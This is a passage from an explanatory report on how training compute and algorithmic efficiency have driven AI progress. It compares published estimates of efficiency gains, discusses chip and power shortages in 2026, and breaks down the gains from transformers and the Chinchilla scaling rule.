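| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
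| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute, date and developer. Ho and colleagues had also attributed most of the progress in language models up to 2023 to compute.

The 80–90% figure is less robust than it looks because it depends on the starting point. It summarizes two results, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The published coefficients reproduce both if the starting point is a tiny model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would give about 62% and 84%.

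The changes in the table avoid this problem, but they rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute because OpenAI has not published the actual figure. The estimate is eight times the figure for Grok 4, whereas Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the effect of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2. The effect also depends on β, which was only 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers. Using that value would reduce the effect further to 1.3, or about half of the improvement.

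Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 the best in the data. Compute again had the largest effect, at +1.5. But their training compute figure for V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seems to count all 671 billion of its parameters, when V3 uses only 37 billion for each token. Using the actual figure, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would cut compute's effect to about 0.5 out of a total change of 1.8. So compute was probably the largest contributor to GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2, but this check doesn't confirm that compute explains nearly all of that lead.

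Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. Some of this saving came from distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then using the original as a teacher. The 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in the table excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

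### Why a regression can't settle the question

Developers did not assign compute to these 809 models at random. A developer might find a better way to filter its training text, test it on small models, and then use it to train a model with ten times the compute. Text quality and compute then rise together, so the regression's estimate of the effect of compute includes some of the gain from better text. Developer effects correct for this only partly, because each company gets a single number for the whole period, and OpenAI, for example, used different methods in 2025 than in 2023.

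Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, so their measure also depends on the amount of training data. A developer who collects and uses twice as much text for a model of the same size doubles the measured compute.

Another difficulty is that the period effects treat a new method as equivalent to multiplying every model's compute by the same factor. If some methods help large models much more than small ones, part of their benefit is counted as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β changed over time, as it might if such methods were spreading. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but it was too uncertain to tell whether β had really changed.

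Controlled scaling experiments show that extra compute lowers the loss when the method stays the same, but they don't show what developers would have achieved by spending the same money on better methods or data. That comparison is needed to tell which input was limiting progress. As Gopher illustrates, the input that grew most may have been the wrong one to increase.

### Signs that compute was plentiful

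Some skeptics in 2018 argued that researchers didn't act as if compute were scarce. In Stanford's DAWNBench contest, the time to train an image classifier on the same eight-GPU machine fell from 15 hours to 3 in about four months. Part of the speedup came from using less precise arithmetic. Most of the techniques were already known, but few research groups had used them. Many groups also chose their training settings by trying every combination on a grid, although more efficient search methods existed.

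This is decent evidence that ordinary research had more compute than it needed. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because by then image classification used about a ten-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo. Researchers may also have wasted compute because it was cheaper than their own time.

Many important ideas also needed little compute to demonstrate. OpenAI itself listed several, including the transformer. The original 2017 transformer took about 15 times as much compute to train as AlexNet and one twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. These figures count only the successful runs, not any failed ones before them.

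More recently, some very large runs have been disappointing. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in 2023, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, even though the largest runs were growing 5× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 coded worse than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

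The extra compute seems to have improved GPT-4.5 about as much as expected, though. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should. Other developers seem to have found ways to get a larger improvement with less compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

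Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict a huge amount of text, and post-training improves its behavior and its skill at particular tasks. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much better use of post-training for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning.

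Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques can match the earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller training run.

This evidence against a compute constraint is weaker than it looks, because the final training run is only a small part of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of projected spending that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, including experiments, in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also suggests that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million to train, so the final run was probably less than a tenth of the 2024 total. Epoch AI has since found that final runs also account for a minority of such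 spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was limiting use of its products and holding back features because of a "severe compute constraint".

A company with limited chips should use them where they help most. When post-training became the better use, it made sense to shrink the final training run, even if compute overall was as scarce as before. According to Epoch AI, applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time to run. Idle chips or a fall in total compute would have been much better evidence that compute no longer mattered.

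Epoch AI says OpenAI may also have lacked suitable post-training data. Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, quotes the GPT-4.5 team as saying "we’re no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", with good text as the new limit. That remark is about pre-training, so it doesn't contradict Altman's complaint about the company as a whole.

Since then, at least one developer seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. According to Globaia, an October 2026 assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, put Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI helping researchers. But running that AI also takes compute, so total compute may still have mattered.

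### The forecast that compute growth would slow

People have predicted the end of rapid compute growth since OpenAI first described it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and calculated that, if the trend continued, costs would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US output, within five to six years. He concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

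*AI and Compute* (2022), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, extended OpenAI's trend and found that if it continued, a single training run in June 2026 would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would be delayed only until May 2027. By the end of 2025, training one model would require every AI chip in every data center for three years. CSET expected growth to slow soon because of cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors. It thought future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

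CSET correctly predicted that the trend would break. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have needed roughly 10³¹ FLOP, about 20,000 times what Grok 4 used. But this part of the forecast was fairly easy to get right, because a doubling time of 3.4 months was almost certain to end.

The prediction that compute would become much less important was wrong. Growth in compute slowed to about 5× a year, which still multiplies it more than 3,000-fold in five years. CSET had also considered a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters. Training it would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year and cost over $2 billion, which CSET described as within the budget of a nation-state. At the chip speed CSET assumed, that training run would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, a private company used slightly more than that on Grok 4, for about $500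 million by Epoch AI's estimate.

CSET underestimated how many chips developers could coordinate. It called coordinating chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and the biggest training run it described used 4,480 GPUs. The largest known data center in late 2026 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.

### What limits developers in 2026

In 2018 a developer could get more compute by paying for it, but by 2026 even the richest companies couldn't buy as much as they wanted. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) collects statements from chip makers and their customers about the shortage. Many of the speakers had something to sell or money to raise, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. But rental prices support the statements. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023,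 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper.

The tightest limit is the manufacture of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and it reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive said supply would not catch up with demand until 2027.

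Memory is also scarce. AI chips need a fast kind made of stacked memory chips, which takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The price of some ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said memory was the bottleneck, a month after Altman had said it was chips.

Electric power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. It can still be the tightest limit for some companies, depending on their contracts, and Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025. Epoch AI finds that a data center drawing a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million US homes use, takes about two years to build.

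Money limits the largest companies less than it limits everyone else. Five of them planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. Congress approved $30 million that year for the program that gives American researchers access to computing power. Anthropic's spending falls between these amounts. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses.

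Data is harder to judge because developers publish little about theirs. Epoch AI lists good pre-training text and suitable reinforcement learning tasks among the possible limits on larger training runs, and more chips alone would not supply either.

Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at 5× a year. If both rates continued and runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of new chips would have to double each year. Longer runs could help for a while, but Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027.

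## How algorithmic efficiency is measured and how fast it has risen

Developers who can't buy more chips can still get more out of each FLOP by using better methods, which have repeatedly cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls range from less than 2× to 60× a year. Much of this spread arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

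### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C) FLOP. Then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. The gain depends on C because a method may help large training runs more than small ones, or the reverse.

For Chinchilla, the old method can be taken as training every model on 300 billion tokens, and the new method as training on 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher followed the old method and used about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the refitted scaling law, a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 914 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so f(5.0 × 10²³) is about 2. The gain is bigger at a larger budget. Matching Chinchilla with the old method would take about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,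 nearly seven times the compute Chinchilla used.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a stated baseline. With the old method as the baseline, Chinchilla's effective compute is 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is how much compute its developers would have needed to get the same result with that method.

### Matching AlexNet with newer methods

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a performance target and count the FLOP used to train newer models until they reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with about a dozen image classifiers that came after AlexNet. Their target was the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, which had the right answer among its top five guesses for 79.1% of photographs.

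The compute needed halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, falling 44-fold in total, which means efficiency rose about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for hardware progress, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. The most efficient model, EfficientNet, needed 1/22 as many passes over the photographs as AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

This is good evidence because Hernandez and Brown trained most of the models themselves and counted the operations. But the figure depends on their choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. They also changed how quickly the newer models' parameter adjustments shrank during training, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. With a harder accuracy target, the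 compute needed halved every 17 months, which is a similar rate. In machine translation, it fell faster, by 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image classifiers became 25 times as efficient, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called this estimate speculative. The 300,000-fold figure comes from AlphaGo Zero, and nobody knows whether methods for training Go programs improved by the same factor as methods for classifying images.

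They suspected that their method underestimates progress, because it counts only the gains made after a model first reaches the target. For example, they guessed that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did, a reduction that a measurement starting with AlphaGo leaves out.

The 44-fold fall in compute is catch-up progress, because AlexNet already had the ability being measured. Frontier progress is the reduction in the compute needed to reach an ability for the first time. It is much harder to measure, because nobody pays to train a model inefficiently with old methods just to see what they could have done.

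### Estimating progress from 231 language models

Retraining many large language models would be very expensive, so researchers usually rely on published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including how well each one predicted the text of Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then added time to the Chinchilla scaling law:

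L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a baseline date. Better methods make a later model perform as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has, and g and h are the rates at which these two gains grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at a rate of g + h.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. They tried about 90 versions of the formula. Combining the ten that predicted best gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

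Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. They extrapolated this figure from their combined estimate, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their preferred halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of only about 7,400-fold over nine years.

Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Even if the 22,000-fold figure is right, compute accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and split the improvement from one model to the other among several factors, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more training text, and 5–40% to better methods. Better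 methods explained only about 7% of the improvement from an early transformer from 2018 to GPT-3.

These shares apply to predicting text after pre-training and leave out anything developers did later to make a model more useful. Ho and colleagues also couldn't separate better methods from better training text, since both reduce the amount of text a model needs.

### How developers' choices could bias the estimate

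Better methods and more compute arrived together, as with the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues compared, which is one reason the interval is so wide. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the estimate itself could also be wrong, because the formula assumes that all models from the same date have equally good methods. Some developers have better methods than others, and they probably take the quality of their methods into account when deciding how much compute and data to use.

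The resulting error could go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods allow developers to use less data, the formula overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year and got estimates of 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

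To gauge the size of the error in practice, Whitfill looked at β, the exponent that describes how quickly extra data reduces the loss. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Their estimate of progress in using data has β in its denominator, so a first guess is that they overstated this progress by a factor of nine. If the same correction applied to their whole estimate, the fall of 2.7× a year would become about 1.1×, and algorithms would hardly have improved.

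Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves out E, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, while the experiments include it. Without E, the formula must fit the whole loss using terms that shrink as models and datasets grow. Since most of the loss never shrinks, the exponents come out small even if developers' choices cause no bias. Ho and colleagues report that including E didn't change their halving time. The ninefold correction is therefore probably much too large, but the bias could still be real, and nobody knows its direction.

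### From predicting text to performing tasks

Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizon instead in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software.

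The models within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families differ in size but share the same methods, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of compute. Within these families, ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. If methods had not changed, this growth would have required training compute to increase roughly 14× a year. Training compute actually grew roughly 4× a year, which suggests that better methods contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5× a year. The 95% interval for that factor is about 1.9× to 37×, and the estimate of how compute affects time horizon is based on only two families of models.

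Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used this equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods. The slope averaged 0.168 across three generations of Llama models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

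This estimate is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, while estimating it from only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range of uncertainty is 1× to 50×. The central estimate rises to 9× if b comes from the models with the best methods at each date rather than from the most capable ones. The equation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

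Both estimates are higher than the 2.7× a year for text prediction, which makes sense because they include improvements in post-training, such as the techniques behind reasoning models. But the intervals overlap too much to show that progress has sped up.

### How fast later models catch up

MIRI's estimate of 16× to 60× a year is based on benchmark scores rather than a scaling law. For a given score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, MIRI finds each model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the compute needed is falling. Repeating this for different scores gives a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×. Results for individual scores range from 2× to nearly 30,000× a year.

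Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowered the average only to 44× and left the median at 16×. One critic had objected that the estimate depended on inefficient models, especially these two, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main reason the estimate was high.

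The objection does explain some of the extreme results. Grok 3 is the first model in the data to score at least 45. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, by the available estimates. Training efficiency did not improve that much in a week. OpenAI's o1 may have reached this level earlier and with less compute than Grok 3, but it is missing from the data because there is no good estimate of its training compute.

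A comparison between two models from the same developer, Alibaba, avoids this problem. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with about a tenth of that training compute, an efficiency gain of 40× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes much longer answers and costs more to run, so some of the saving in training compute came from using more inference compute.

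If developers trained newer models specifically for the benchmarks, MIRI's method would also count the resulting gains as progress. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their own scale of ability and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered these less reliable than their main estimate. The MIRI researcher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

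A rate well above 3× is still plausible for catch-up progress. Unlike the first developer to reach an ability, those that follow know it is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the first model's outputs.

### The price of running a model

Researchers can also measure efficiency by price, because companies publish what they charge per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on several benchmarks. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

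Some of this fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies accepting lower profits. To exclude the effect of lower profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed an efficiency gain of about 3× a year to better methods, including distillation. Training language models to predict text has become more efficient at close to the same rate. Hernandez and Brown had also found similar rates of efficiency gain for training and running image classifiers.

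Earlier estimates of how fast prices were falling went as high as 1,000× a year. They used the price per token, but reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer, so a model with a low price per token can still have a high price per task. The rate also depends heavily on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell 31× a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7× a year for the lowest.

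Meanwhile, running the best available models on these benchmarks became 3× to 18× more expensive each year. On GPQA-Diamond, roughly half of the improvement in scores coincided with higher spending on running the models. Costs at the frontier rose despite cheaper inference because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) casts some doubt on whether the price per task is still falling. Its index multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, and adjusts for quality. From April 2025 the index rose by 0.31 a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the price could have fallen by more than 40% a year or more than doubled. This uncertainty comes mainly from the token counts, which reflect each model's behavior in the summer of 2026 and miss any earlier changes. Gundlach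 and colleagues' data begin a year earlier, so this result doesn't refute the fall they found.

### Five years at 3× and at 16×

The table shows how much the main estimates depend on what they measure. The figure for running costs excludes cheaper hardware and lower profits.

| Estimate | Ability held fixed | Which compute | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | Training | 1.7× |
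| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | Pre-training | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | Training | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | Training | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | Training | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scores on single benchmarks | Running | About 3× |

Differences in the yearly rate of efficiency gains compound. At 3× a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls 243-fold in five years. At 16× a year, it falls about a million-fold. MIT FutureTech estimated that training a model like Claude Opus on rented chips would cost $105 million in 2026. If chip prices stayed the same, training a model of the same ability in 2031 would cost about $430,000 at 3× a year and $100 at 16×.

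The $100 figure is a good reason not to extend the faster rate that far. Most of MIRI's lines cover about a year or less, and nobody has observed a fall of 16× a year for five years. Comparisons over longer periods suggest much slower progress. By a rough estimate, better methods and training text made GPT-2's abilities 40 times cheaper to reproduce between 2019 and 2026, which is only 1.7× a year, the same rate as for AlexNet. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the compute needed for more advanced abilities may be falling faster.

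Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep AI progress accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. This happened in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

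## Where the efficiency gains came from

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If that is wrong, some of the progress they attribute to better methods is actually the effect of extra compute. The estimates also tend to include gains from better training text, so a high estimate doesn't mean that researchers found many new algorithms.

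### Gains that grow with compute

A scale-dependent improvement is a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. This happens when adding compute reduces loss faster under the new method than under the old one.

Suppose the reducible loss, the part above what an ideal predictor would have, falls as C^−0.06 with the old method and as C^−0.09 with the new one, where C is training compute. Suppose also that the two methods do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the old method uses C FLOP, the new method reaches the same loss with C′ FLOP, where

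C′/10¹⁵ = (C/10¹⁵)^(0.06/0.09) = (C/10¹⁵)^(2/3)

An old-method run of 10¹⁸ FLOP uses 1,000 times the starting compute of 10¹⁵ FLOP. Since 1,000^(2/3) is 100, the new method needs only 100 times the starting compute, or 10¹⁷ FLOP, a 10-fold gain. An old-method run of 10²¹ FLOP uses a million times the starting compute, and the new method needs 10,000 times, or 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain has grown to 100-fold without any new invention. A researcher who only had enough compute to compare the methods at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen no difference.

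### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

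| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling the numbers in the network before each block of calculation, not after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW for adjusting weights, not plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position, not the 2017 encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer neuron design, not GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | Under 1.05× |

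These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate results predicts that reversing four of the changes at once would make the model need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. (Comparing individual training runs instead of the curves fitted to them gives 2.7 times.) Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each era worked well together, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in its original setting. They also found that papers introducing a new component usually reported larger gains than later tests did.

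Their models were too small to test mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, so they used published comparisons to estimate an efficiency gain of about twofold. Together, the changes whose benefits didn't seem to depend on scale reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

So a developer who had the transformer in 2017, but whose compute stayed the same, would have gained little from the next six years of work on its design. But FLOP counts miss some of the value of that work, because several of these components make training more stable. A large run that keeps breaking down is useless, even if it needs few FLOP in theory.

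### From LSTMs to transformers

Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer can access any earlier token in the passage directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute, C. Reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, C^−0.089 for one with 2017-style components, and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

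The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, which is good evidence that the newer components don't become much more valuable with scale, at least in this range. The LSTM is clearly different. It needed nearly 8 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and about 25 times as much to reach 4.4, according to the fitted curves. (These are very weak models. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5% for the right token, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla.)

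The exponents also show how much more transformers benefit from extra compute than LSTMs do. Halving the reducible loss would take about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a modern transformer. It is therefore hard to divide the credit between the transformer and the growth in compute, since each would have achieved much less without the other.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

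The second scale-dependent change was Chinchilla's correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Chinchilla replaced this with a rule that both should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each.

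Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to his small models, a parameter count that left out the part of the network that stores the vocabulary, and a warm-up of fixed length at the start of every run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the error wasted, without training any models. They used the Chinchilla scaling law to predict the loss for the model sizes and amounts of text given by Kaplan's rule, then worked out how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. But they used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The last column shows the same calculation with the corrected constants.

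| Training compute (FLOP) | Model by Kaplan's rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10²³ | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 7.3× | 3.9× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules perform equally well, so an experiment of that size could not have revealed the mistake. This supports the view that developers found it late because it had made little difference until then.

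### Extrapolating to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023. The current version of the paper finds a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs, which breaks down like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
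| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | About 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. If this is right, the apparently steady progress in algorithms came largely from two ideas that became more valuable as developers bought more compute. The total is less than a sixth of 22,000, and the difference could come from better text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations that nobody has measured.

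The 3,360 figure is far less certain than the breakdown suggests. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also recalculated the total with the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that restriction, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case.

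In a February 2026 essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, objected to the extrapolation. The experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the paper draws conclusions about runs as large as 10²³ FLOP. The difference in slope could change over that gap of about five orders of magnitude. Nobody is likely to check directly, because a very large LSTM would cost a lot to train and have little use.

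The LSTMs may also have been held back by poorly chosen settings. Turning off dropout, which the standard LSTM recipe called for, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Another overlooked setting could matter just as much, especially at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well. They did rule out the possibility that their LSTMs were too shallow by testing two-layer versions, which did worse at every size.

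Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the importance of scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as twofold at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

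The paper also covers only the period up to mid-2023. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader lists more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including Muon, a method of adjusting weights that the reader credits with about a twofold gain. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques are important but fall outside the period they were trying to explain.

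The direction of the paper's findings seems more reliable than its numbers. LSTMs and transformers scaled differently over the range where researchers trained both, and the Chinchilla correction matters more in larger runs under either set of constants. It is still unclear whether the total gain was 500-fold or 30,000-fold.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline

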